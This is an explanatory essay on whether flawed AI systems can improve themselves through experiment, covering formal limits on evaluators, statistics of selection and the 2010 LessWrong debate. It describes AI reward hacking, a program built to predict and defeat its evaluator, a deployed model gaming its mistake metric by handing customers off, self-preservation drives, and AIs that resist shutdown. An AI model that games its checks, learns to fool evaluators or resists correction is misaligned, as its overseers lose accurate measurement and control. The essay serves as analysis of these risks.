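# Can a flawed AI system improve itself by experiment, and must it be flawless to be dangerous?

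## What do the two sides claim about flawed machines that improve themselves?

Recursive self-improvement is a still largely hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes itself or designs its successor, and each round of gains makes it better at producing the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines. He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in the online magazine Mind Matters, 2019).

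Several companies now pursue self-improving AI as a business. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reported for the German weekly Der Spiegel that some of them expect a breakthrough soon and are raising hundreds of millions in capital. "Foom" is slang for runaway, very fast self-improvement.

### The sceptical argument

One objection to fearing this process starts from the machine's own defects. It runs as follows.

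1. A system judges changes to itself with its own judgement.
2. That judgement is flawed, so some flaws escape it.
3. The system's self-correction is therefore imperfect.
4. Only a system that had corrected itself almost completely would be dangerous.

The sceptic concludes that a flawed system will not become dangerous by repairing itself. The word "judgement" here does not imply consciousness. Salib (2026) says the same of the mental terms he uses in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, because a capable enough system will act as if it had mental states, and his arguments require only that.

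The third premise does not by itself establish the conclusion. A system that finds a tenth of its flaws is imperfect, but so is one that finds 999 in every thousand and has corrected itself almost completely. To reach the conclusion, a sceptic has to add that the remaining flaws are numerous, or that they do damage out of proportion to their number. Some critics go further and reject the belief that a machine could go on improving itself indefinitely, calling it the "bootstrap fallacy" (a label that J. Storrs Hall discussed in 2007).

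People who reject the sceptical conclusion usually dispute two of the argument's claims. They deny that a system must rely on its own judgement, because it can test its changes by experiment. They also deny that a system must be nearly perfect to be dangerous, because beating humans in the abilities that matter would be enough. Neither objection requires self-correction to be perfect.

### How developers train and test a model

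Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that produce text (including computer code) one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training rather than by hand. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The program then computes a penalty, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the penalty, shifts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

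Developers then typically train the model further, using people's ratings of its answers and tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. This stage makes high-scoring answers more probable. No one ever goes through the parameters one by one, and they can contain a flaw that neither the developers nor the model can find just by reading them.

Whether training already counts as self-improvement depends partly on how the term is defined. Creighton (2019), in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who was willing to call training "a kind of self-improvement" because the system gets better at its task. He reserved the full term for a system that redesigns itself, and at the time a human still had to supply the new code and the new training algorithm. That division of labour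 has since shifted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that human review of this code had become a new bottleneck.

Here, self-improvement means any change a system makes to itself or its successor that raises its performance. Self-correction is the narrower case in which the system finds and repairs errors in its own answers, code or trained parameters. For example, a model that rewrites its software to run twice as fast has improved itself without correcting any errors.

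In an experiment on a model, a researcher or the model itself changes one thing (such as the training data, the instructions or the code around the model), runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and compares the scores. An evaluator, which may be a test, a program, another model or a person, then determines whether to keep the change.

A new version of a chess program can be tested by playing it against the old one, and neither program has to identify its own weaknesses for the test to work. The test is slow, however. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a gain of 1 per cent takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. A simple calculation shows why 10,000 games are too few. If no game ends in a draw, two equally good programs would each win about 5,000,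 with a standard deviation of 50 (the square root of 10,000 × ½ × ½). A score of 5,050 to 4,950 is only one standard deviation from even, and a new program that was no better than the old one would do at least that well by luck about one time in six. Over 40,000 games, the same edge would be two standard deviations from even.

### Where the reply attacks

Outside feedback is information about success that does not come from the system's own judgement, such as the result of a chess match or a program run. Suppose a model has learned the wrong order for the inputs of a software function. It will write the mistake into its code and may well approve the code when rereading it, but the program will still crash when a computer runs it. This feedback does not depend on what the model learned, so the first premise of the sceptical argument fails for errors of this sort.

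Experiments still require judgement, though, because someone has to choose the test and interpret the result, and a test can measure the wrong thing. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, as when a program passes its tests by recognising the test cases and printing the expected answers. Researchers guard against this with a held-out test, which they keep out of the improvement process and use afterwards to check whether the gain is real. This check can also fail, and there are proofs that no evaluator catches every flaw in every program. A defender of the reply can accept all of this, because the reply only requires experiments to catch enough of what introspection misses.

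Kumar's account of recursive self-improvement has the same modest requirements. He told Creighton that the scenario rests on two "mostly uncontroversial" assumptions, that highly competent agents are possible in theory and that a sequence of local improvements can reach them. Neither assumption requires flawless judgement. The second may be more disputable than he suggests, since a sequence of small steps can get stuck well short of the best design.

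The other objection concerns how good a system must be to be dangerous. Here, "superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task, but not necessarily at others. Turchin distinguishes average performance from reliability using DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 despite losing the fourth game badly. He also imagines two systems with about the same average. One solves ten problems out of ten at a difficulty of 100, while the other solves nine out of ten at 110 and fails miserably on the last. The steadier system is better suited to a self-driving car, and the erratic one to a research laboratory, where peak performance matters more. The erratic system is useful there without being "almost completely corrected", and it may not need to be almost completely corrected to be dangerous either.

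Turchin goes further and argues that dangerous self-improvement could begin in a system that is very good at writing code and poor at most other things. He argues that this imbalance would add to the danger because the system could not model people or understand their goals. His example is Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that revised its own problem-solving rules. Eurisko supports the claim that a narrow system can start improving itself, but it never threatened anyone, so it is not evidence that such a system would be dangerous.

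Turchin also argues that a system could reach a mild form of superintelligence without any recursive process, by combining small gains in hardware, learning and code across some thirty sublevels. If each sublevel gave a gain of 10 per cent and the gains multiplied, the total would be about seventeenfold. But he says only that the gains "could be" multiplicative, and if they added instead, the total would be only fourfold.

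### The 2010 discussion

Both positions had already appeared in November 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, in a dispute over the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A few days earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had criticised the institute's position in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He summarised the "Scary Idea" as the claim that anyone who built an advanced artificial general intelligence (a system able to handle roughly any problem that people can) without a provably friendly design would probably set off a very rapid takeoff, likely producing a superhuman system whose values left no room for humans. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense given its premises, but he did not accept the premises.

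*What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), the post that opened the LessWrong discussion, asked for the institute's probabilities and the reasoning behind them. It asked how likely a gradual, controllable development was compared with an intelligence explosion, and whether superhuman intelligence would be a serious risk at all without technologies such as advanced nanotechnology. It also asked about the chance of an "abulic" AI, one that cannot properly decide or act. That possibility is important to the sceptical case because a machine with a defective mind might do very little.

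In the comments, the sceptic, writing as XiXiDu, argued that faulty software usually fails to do its job. He found it odd to suppose that programmers would succeed in programming a machine to try to improve itself and measure its success, but fail at what he considered the easier task of specifying when it should stop.

Another participant answered that faulty software often does its job, but with side effects or only in perfect conditions. His example was the buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it, which attackers can exploit. Such bugs do harm because the software containing them works well enough for people to use. This seems right, and it applies to self-improvement by experiment too, because testing tends to remove the flaws that stop a program from working and leave the others.

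XiXiDu was answering a commenter who had claimed that an AI need not be especially clever to overrun humans. It would have to avoid the particular ways humans are idiots, "even if it's a total idiot in other ways we can't counter-exploit". His evidence was that people fall for crude email frauds, pyramid schemes and stock bubbles. These examples are good evidence that humans are easy to deceive, but they don't show whether a machine with large defects of its own could keep exploiting this weakness once people had noticed. The claim also depends heavily on the proviso that humans can't exploit the machine's flaws in return. Someone also replied to XiXiDu that an AI need not improve itself at all, since copying itself might be enough to wipe the world's computers or crash the economy by accident.

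Another commenter thought the two sides had different machines in mind. XiXiDu seemed to picture an AI that carries out an assigned task and then displays a prompt, while his critics pictured one that maximises some quantity for as long as it runs. A defect will often make the first kind botch its task, but the second may still work extremely well if the defect is in what it maximises.

Goertzel, who joined the discussion himself, expected that a formal version of the argument would leave the probabilities too widely spread to support either the Scary Idea or complacency. Someone else pointed out that, without data, the numbers could only come from intuition.

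### Flaws of ability and flaws of aim

Much of the disagreement over faulty software comes from using the word "flaw" for two different things. A flaw of ability, such as a chess program's tendency to misjudge endgames, makes a system worse at reaching whatever goals it has. A flaw of aim is a goal or habit that people consider wrong but that need not make the system any worse at reaching its goals. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, programmers tell a machine to make humanity happy and define happiness by pictures of people smiling. A very able machine could meet that instruction with drugs or facial surgery.

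XiXiDu's remark about software that fails to do its job applies to flaws in a system's ability. The machine with the smiling pictures has a flawed aim, but it does its job as specified. The sceptical argument relies on some flaws escaping correction, so how reassuring it is depends on which flaws remain. A remaining flaw in ability keeps the system weaker than it might be. But a system may repair only what it regards as a flaw, and a flawed aim is no disadvantage by the system's own standards.

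### Three kinds of danger

How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the kind of harm. An AI needs little more than access to something important to cause an accident, meaning harm that nobody intended. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI that brought down the world's economy while failing at a financial scheme. More flaws make accidents more likely, so the claim that only a nearly flawless system would be dangerous is wrong for accidents.

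Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Salib cites a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues on AI in drug discovery, where software that helps chemists find medicines can also help them find poisons. The user chooses the goal, and a system that is wrong most of the time may still be useful if the user can tell which suggestions are good and discard the rest.

The remaining danger is an AI that pursues a goal people object to and that they cannot switch off or correct. The sceptic's fourth premise is most plausible here, because opponents would be looking for the system's weaknesses, and any flaw might help them stop it. But the system could have flaws and still be dangerous if its opponents did not find in time the ones they could exploit.

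None of these dangers strictly depends on self-improvement. Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI and statistics researcher then at Harvard, argued in 2015 that the risk to humanity remains even without an intelligence explosion. According to Mind Matters, she expected developers to keep improving their systems up to the physical limits, which probably lie above human intelligence in many respects, and she expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation by default. Salib, who doubts that AI systems will want to improve themselves, concludes that if self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, regulators should redouble their attention to the other risks.

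## Is self-correction bound to be imperfect?

The third premise of the sceptical argument, that a flawed system's self-correction stays imperfect, might mean only that present machines make mistakes. That would still allow a better evaluator to make fewer mistakes, and some later one to make none. But a sceptic can make the stronger claim that however often a system replaces its evaluator with a better one, the evaluator will always get some possible change wrong. If so, no machine could ever correct itself perfectly.

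*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this stronger claim for systems whose changes must pass an automatic check.

### A program that does the opposite

They treat an AI system as a program. The current program is p, and a proposed replacement is q. Each has a true score, J, which measures how good it really is. J need not be computable, since it may depend on what the program does over an unlimited time. The evaluator, V, is a program that takes p and q as inputs and returns 1 to accept the change or 0 to reject it. V must always halt, because otherwise it might never return an answer. V could be a reward model, for example, which scores another model's outputs.

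Moser and colleagues want the evaluator V to be sound, meaning it accepts a change only if J(q) > J(p), and complete, meaning it accepts every change for which J(q) > J(p). Either property is easy to get alone, since an evaluator that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Their Theorem 1 is that no evaluator can have both properties for every p and q.

The proof gives a program a score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and a score of 0 if it does anything else, including running for ever. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score J(p) is 0. The replacement q first runs V on the pair (p, q). It then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.

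If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1, which is better than p, so V is not complete. V always halts, so it must either accept or reject q, and therefore it cannot be both sound and complete.

The proof needs q to run V on q's own code. This isn't circular, because Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that programs with access to their own code exist. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that the same theorem implies that machines can reproduce themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem of self-reproduction in the late 1940s, and his solution was a machine that carries its own description on a tape.

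Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and claim no new mathematical techniques. They add an explicit program that defeats the evaluator by predicting its verdict, which they regard as the formal counterpart of a model that learns to exploit its tests. They use the simple score only for convenience, since the same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another.

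How much this helps the sceptic depends on how often such programs occur. The theorem gives no frequency, and q is contrived because it has to be built around one particular evaluator. But a low error rate on ordinary proposals is less reassuring if the proposals come from a system that can predict the evaluator, since that system could search for the exceptions.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

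A designer might hope to avoid the problem with a search program that looks through a list of proposals and returns one improvement whenever the list contains any. This seems easier than judging every proposal, because the program could skip awkward candidates. Moser and colleagues even let it read the code of the program that generates the list.

Their Theorem 2 shows that this fails too. They construct a list with one special candidate at the top, followed by endless copies of the old program. The special candidate runs the search program on this list and outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if not. If the search program picks the candidate, the candidate is no better than the old program. If it doesn't, the candidate is the only improvement on the list, and the search program has missed it, either by reporting that there are no improvements or by returning a copy of the old program.

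An evaluator could toss coins so that no candidate can predict its verdict, but it still could not always halt and give the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds for every pair of programs. Suppose it could. Then only a finite number of coin sequences would matter for any given pair. A second program, using no coins, could work through all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the change if that probability was at least one half. This program would always halt and always be right, which Theorem 1 forbids.

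Keeping the evaluator's code secret has a similar limitation. It gives real practical protection, because a system that cannot read the code cannot build the program that defeats the evaluator. But that program still exists, and the system may learn to predict the evaluator from a long enough record of acceptances and rejections.

The theorems do not cover an evaluator that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always halts. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic process, though people could still judge wrongly.

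### What a time limit restores

The impossibility depends on letting programs run without a time limit. Real tests have time limits, and Theorem 3 covers the case of a T-step limit. Moser and colleagues define a bounded score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. They also limit the number of proposals and the time allowed for generating each one. A search program can then run the old program for up to T steps, do the same for each proposal, and return the first proposal with a higher bounded score. It always halts, never returns a change that fails to raise the bounded score, and always finds an improvement if the proposals include one.

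The contrary candidate no longer works. To do the opposite of what the search program predicts, it must first run the search program, which itself runs candidates for up to T steps. The candidate therefore can't finish within T steps, so its bounded score is 0.

These guarantees cover only the bounded score, however, and Proposition 2 shows how misleading that score can be. A program might get all ten of its tasks right, but always just after the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. If each update then brings one task within the limit but breaks another slow one, the bounded score rises while the true score falls.

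| Version | Right within the limit (bounded score) | Right but late | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An evaluator that makes no errors in judging the bounded score accepts all five updates, and the program ends up half as good as it was. None of these versions predicts or exploits the evaluator. This example supports scepticism better than Theorem 1 does, because software updates commonly trade thoroughness for speed. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted its proposals to the timing of those longer tests.

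### An evaluator that never accepts a bad change

The damage in the table comes from counting late answers as wrong. An evaluator can instead count them as unknown, and a worked example shows the advantages and disadvantages of doing so.

Under the simple score described earlier, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. If T is a million steps, the evaluator runs the old program and the new one for up to a million steps each. It accepts the change if and only if the old program has halted with a wrong answer and the new one has halted with the right answer. Every acceptance is then correct by the true score as well as the bounded one, because both programs have finished and more time could not change their answers.

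The evaluator also misses real improvements, such as a new program that gives the right answer at step 1,000,001. A higher limit would accept that program, but some other program would be slower still. If the old program runs forever, its true score is 0, but it never visibly fails, so the evaluator will not replace it under any limit.

The program from Theorem 1 does no harm here. It has to run the evaluator before it can answer, and the evaluator runs it for up to a million steps, so the program cannot finish within that limit. The evaluator rejects the program, which then outputs 1. The evaluator has missed an improvement, as the theorem requires, but has not accepted anything bad.

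The same approach works for a set of tasks. The new program's true score is at least the number of tasks it gets right in time. The old program's true score is at most the total number of tasks minus those it has visibly got wrong. The evaluator accepts the change if the new program's minimum is above the old program's maximum. If, out of ten tasks, an old program gets three right and six wrong and doesn't finish one, its true score is at most four, so the evaluator will accept a new program that gets five right in time.

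This evaluator would have rejected every update in the table. Version 0 has no visible failures, so its true score could be as high as ten, while version 1 gets only one task right in time. At the last step, version 4 could have a true score of six, while version 5 has five. Every change the evaluator accepts raises the true score, so a series of accepted changes cannot lower it. However, the evaluator may keep a program that leaves many tasks unfinished, no matter how poor that program is.

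All this assumes that the tasks measure what matters and that each program gives the same answer every time, so luck doesn't affect the results. Under those assumptions, the sceptic is right that the evaluator is imperfect, but it errs only by missing improvements, so the system can still get better and never gets worse.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a better-known design, the Gödel machine, which requires proof and not just tests. The program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a mathematical proof that the change will raise its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The system still evaluates its own changes, but high confidence in a change isn't enough without a proof.

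A proof can establish things that a test can't, such as that a program will never halt or that it gives the right answer on infinitely many inputs. In Moser and colleagues' terms, the Gödel machine is sound because it accepts a change only if the benefit follows from its premises. But a valid proof can still recommend a harmful change if those premises misdescribe the hardware or the outside world. The proof also concerns whatever utility the designers wrote down, which may not be what they wanted.

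However, many beneficial changes have no proof the machine could find. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, any evaluator that demands proofs must miss infinitely many real improvements. By working through all possible proofs, a computer could list every change such an evaluator would accept. But no computer can list every real improvement, because sometimes the old program runs forever, and no general method can confirm this. So the list of provable improvements is incomplete. It must be missing infinitely many, since otherwise a programmer could complete it by hand.

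Proofs are also very hard to produce for realistic systems. To alter a language model, a Gödel machine would need to prove that changing some of the model's billions of parameters will improve the model's behaviour in a world that nobody has fully described. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have abandoned such proofs and rely on statistical evidence instead. One system they cite, STOP, keeps a change to its code solely because the new version does better on external benchmarks. Such systems can find improvements that nobody could prove, but they can also accept harmful changes.

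### Can a system improve without help from outside?

The results discussed so far concern an evaluator's mistakes. Some sceptics argue instead that a system revising itself without outside help can improve only so far, even if it makes no mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites two formal results to this effect, one about information and the other about which questions a program can answer. Both depend on assumptions that a summary can easily omit.

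*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) considers a language model that trains on its own output. The first version of the paper argued that such a model inevitably degenerates as the share of outside data in its training approaches zero. A revised version makes a narrower claim about a new model that learns only to predict text written by the old model. The new model's average training penalty is the sum of the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the new model can't change, and a measure of the mismatch between the two models, which is zero when they are identical. The penalty is therefore lowest when the new model copies the old one exactly, including all its errors, and nothing in the training pushes the new model to be better.

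In practice the student learns from a limited sample, which makes things worse. Zenil measures diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ. In a simplified model, each generation exactly reproduces the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the previous generation, and each round removes on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 outputs per round, about 37 per cent of the original diversity would remain after 1,000 rounds. Zenil does not claim that real neural networks follow this formula.

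His calculations also show why the original claim was too strong. Suppose outside data makes up half of the mixture in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. Both the outside share and the model's error approach zero. After 99 rounds, the share is 1 per cent and 1 per cent of the original error is left. If the share shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the original error always remains. The remaining error depends on the total correction the model has received, which can't be worked out from the latest share alone.

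Zenil also accepts that outside feedback need not be human text. It can come from the rules of chess when a program learns from its own games, from a separate proof checker, or from timing a program that has tried to speed up its own code. His remaining doubt is about systems meant to improve in every field. Winning at chess is a limited task, but these systems would eventually have to improve their own tests, and it is unclear what would then stop them from mistaking agreement with themselves for being right. This seems to be the sceptic's best remaining point, and the example of chess doesn't answer it.

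A related argument is that computation cannot create information about the outside world. This is true in the sense of the data-processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add to the information they contain about their source. But a system may not yet have extracted everything its data contain. Suppose one of eight boxes holds a coin. Identifying that box takes three bits of information, all of which the boxes contain from the start. Someone who has opened four of them has gained only two bits on average. Opening the rest adds no information to the boxes, but the searcher can learn more by doing so. A system can likewise improve by working out the consequences of the data it already has.

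Lu (2026), in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, approaches the question through computability, the study of which problems a program can solve given unlimited time and memory. The paper starts with the set of all problems that programs can decide with access to some fixed source of information. A system with that access can rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting, any finite number of times. But the whole process still amounts to one program with the same access, so it cannot decide anything outside the original set. In particular, it cannot solve its own version of the halting problem, which is to determine for every program with the same access whether that program will eventually stop.

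This limit is real but very loose. Every chess program, from one that plays like a beginner to one that beats the world champion, falls within what an ordinary computer can compute. Lu says that his result puts no ceiling on practical improvement. In one of his examples, a system keeps a growing table of answers it has already worked out slowly, so the range of questions it can answer quickly increases without end. In his experiments, a learning program that revised its own way of choosing questions adapted when the tasks changed, but a simple fixed rule did even better and examined only about one sixty-fifth as many samples.

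Lu also distinguishes being right from knowing that one is right. A system asked whether a program will ever halt could answer "no" at first, run the program, and switch to "yes" if the program stops. It would change its answer at most once and always end up correct. But while the answer is still "no", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. A system might therefore correct itself completely on such a problem without anyone, including the system, being able to confirm it.

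Chen and colleagues note that none of these theorems limits what a system could achieve by improving itself in bounded ways under human direction. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines Lu's result with limits on verification and information. It too describes the outcome as an upper bound that does not mean "capability cannot grow".

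Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could only make something worse than themselves, but that machines above it could build others more capable than themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models would cross a similar threshold if they became able to simulate their own workings, and they see no evidence that current models have crossed it. They present this as a judgement about how the models are built, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem alone. The mathematics shows that no automatic evaluator can be right about every possible change, so perfect self-correction is impossible in general. But an evaluator as simple as the million-step test can still deliver some improvement without ever accepting a change for the worse.

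## How can an experiment reveal a flaw that the system cannot see?

A test can show which of two versions is better without anyone identifying the flaw in the worse one, as with the chess programs. A system that improves itself by experiment repeats such tests.

1. Make altered copies of the current system.
2. Run the copies and the current system on the same tasks.
3. Measure how well each of them did.
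4. If the best copy beats the current system, put it in the current system's place. Otherwise, keep the current system.
5. Start again from whichever system won.

The model described earlier has learned the wrong order for the inputs of a software function. If its developers train a hundred copies on slightly different data, a few may happen to learn the right order. Those copies will write more programs that run, so they will score higher, and the loop will keep one of them.

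This only works if the copies differ in whether they have the flaw, and if the flaw doesn't distort the measurement. If all hundred copies learned the wrong order, no test could pick out a better one. And if the test were just asking the original model whether the code looked right, the copies with the wrong order would do well.

Biological evolution improves organisms in a similar way. Mutations change them at random, and organisms with helpful changes tend to leave more offspring. Evolution produced eyes without any understanding of optics, but it needed an enormous number of generations, partly because most mutations do no good.

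Developers can aim their changes better than that. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for improving a model that handles complaints at a food-delivery company. A separate, more powerful model finds mistakes in its conversations and proposes repairs, and the developers train a new version on the repairs. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well on simulated conversations, holds up with real customers and gets a person's approval. The diagnosis helps produce promising candidates, but a wrong diagnosis need not do lasting harm, because the old version stays in service if the new one does worse.

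### The arithmetic of an imperfect test

No evaluator is right about every possible change, but selection can work with a test that is often wrong. Suppose the true quality of the altered copies follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Their test scores are also normal, and the correlation between score and true quality is ρ, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. If a developer tests n copies and keeps the one with the highest score, its true quality will exceed that of the average copy by an expected

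ρ × σ × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The formula follows from two facts. The highest of n scores is, on average, m(n) standard deviations above the mean score. A copy that scores z standard deviations above the mean is, on average, only ρz standard deviations above the mean in true quality, because luck accounts for part of a high score.

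| Copies tested (n) | m(n) | Expected gain if ρ = 0.5 | Expected gain if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28σ | 0.11σ |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77σ | 0.31σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25σ | 0.50σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62σ | 0.65σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93σ | 0.77σ |

With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.5, the gain is about 1.25σ. With a perfect test, the developer would need only about six copies for the same gain, so a poorer test increases the number of copies needed but doesn't prevent improvement. If the correlation is zero, the expected gain is zero however many copies the developer tests.

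Testing more copies is a weak substitute for a better test. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives an approximation whose main term, for large n, is the square root of 2 ln n, which grows very slowly. A perfect test of 100 copies yields a gain of 2.51σ. To get the same gain from a test with a correlation of 0.5, a developer would have to test about two million copies.

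These gains are relative to the average copy, which may well be worse than the current system. Suppose it is worse by σ. With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.5, the winner is still 0.25σ better than the current system on average. With a correlation of 0.3, selection recovers only 0.75σ, so the winner is on average 0.25σ worse. The correlation has to be above about 0.4 for the winner to be an improvement on average. The reply to the sceptic therefore requires a reasonably good test, and the more harm a typical change does, the better the test has to be.

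### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even if the winner were worse than the current system, its score would make it look better to the developer, because the copy with the highest score is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose each copy's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, true quality accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the scores (0.5 squared), so the scores have a standard deviation of 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. The top-scoring of 100 copies will score about 5σ above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25σ above average, so three quarters of its apparent lead is luck.

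With a correlation of 0.3, the best score is about 8.4σ above the average copy's. In the example where the average copy is 1σ worse than the current system, the winner would appear 7.4σ better than the current system but would actually be 0.25σ worse.

A held-out test corrects for this because the luck that helped the winner does not carry over to new tasks, so the winner's expected score on them equals its true quality. Even a short held-out test would usually reveal that most of the 7.4σ lead was luck. Showing that the winner was slightly worse than the current system would be much harder, requiring about 650 times as many tasks as the original test for a deficit of 0.25σ to stand out by two standard deviations. Developers can sometimes run a test this long because only the winner has to take it. However, if they use the held-out results to choose among many more candidates, the winner's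 curse returns.

Jiang and colleagues trained four candidates for the latest version of the food-delivery model, ran them all on the same 559 simulated conversations, and deployed the one with the highest combined score. It scored 96.07, against 95.53 for the previous version. It failed about six more cases than that version but made confirmed mistakes in about twelve fewer. Since it was the best of four on that test, the margin is probably somewhat inflated. In a separate test with real customers, the share of conversations rated good was 1.73 percentage points higher for the new version than for the commercial model it was meant to replace. But if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

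### When a higher score means a worse system

A held-out test removes only the errors that change from one test to the next. If the evaluator shares the system's flaw, it will make the same error each time, and adding more held-out tasks will not remove it. For example, a grader that has learned the wrong order for a function's inputs will mark down copies that have learned the right order, so the correlation between score and quality may be negative. At a correlation of −0.2, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 copies lowers true quality by 0.5σ, and choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 lowers it by 0.65σ.

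Jiang and colleagues use an outside model to diagnose failures because they expect a model that diagnosed its own failures to reinforce its errors. But an outside model offers less protection than it might seem to, because it may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

A system can also learn to raise its test score without getting better at its task. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Unlike luck, a trick that raises the score can pass from one version to the next and become more common with each round. One experimental version of the food-delivery model made confirmed mistakes in only 1.88 per cent of its simulated conversations, slightly fewer than the version the company deployed. It did this by handing customers over to human staff in its first reply, which left it few chances to make a mistake. A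 loop that counted only mistakes would have selected this version over the deployed one. A second measure revealed the trick, because the version handled only 15.1 per cent of cases correctly.

Rare but enormous errors can also make the selection formula fail. Suppose a test measures quality perfectly, except that the grading program crashes at random on one copy in a thousand and awards it a maximum score that no working test can give. With 10 copies the expected gain is 1.52σ, and with 100 it is 2.27σ. But with 1,000 copies there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash, which would make the winner a random copy, so the expected gain falls to 1.19σ. With 10,000 copies, a crash is almost certain and the gain practically disappears.

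This is a crude version of a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result for scores that are the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back towards the average as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then almost entirely error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality instead rises without limit.

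*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how selection remains useful while quality has a heavier tail than the errors, stops helping as the errors' tail grows heavier, and can eventually do harm. Selection by experiment should therefore be fairly safe when a few changes bring very large real gains and the test is merely noisy, and more dangerous when the real gains are all modest and the test is occasionally badly wrong.

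Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. This is only partly reassuring, because their favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't. In one of their examples, the test is exact for very good and very bad candidates, but adds normal errors with a standard deviation of 2σ to the scores of everyone within σ of the average. These errors have light tails and average out to zero. But candidates who are really 6σ above average are far rarer than mediocre candidates with errors large enough to score 6σ, so choosing the highest scores almost always means choosing mediocre candidates.

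Yano and colleagues study a similar effect when a model generates n answers to a question and a reward model picks one. Right answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the highest score of all will eventually belong to a wrong answer. With normal scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

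If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.3 points larger, this happens at about 260 answers. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points larger, it happens at about seven. The formula is only a rough guide at such small numbers, but it explains how a test can help when there are few candidates and do harm when there are many.

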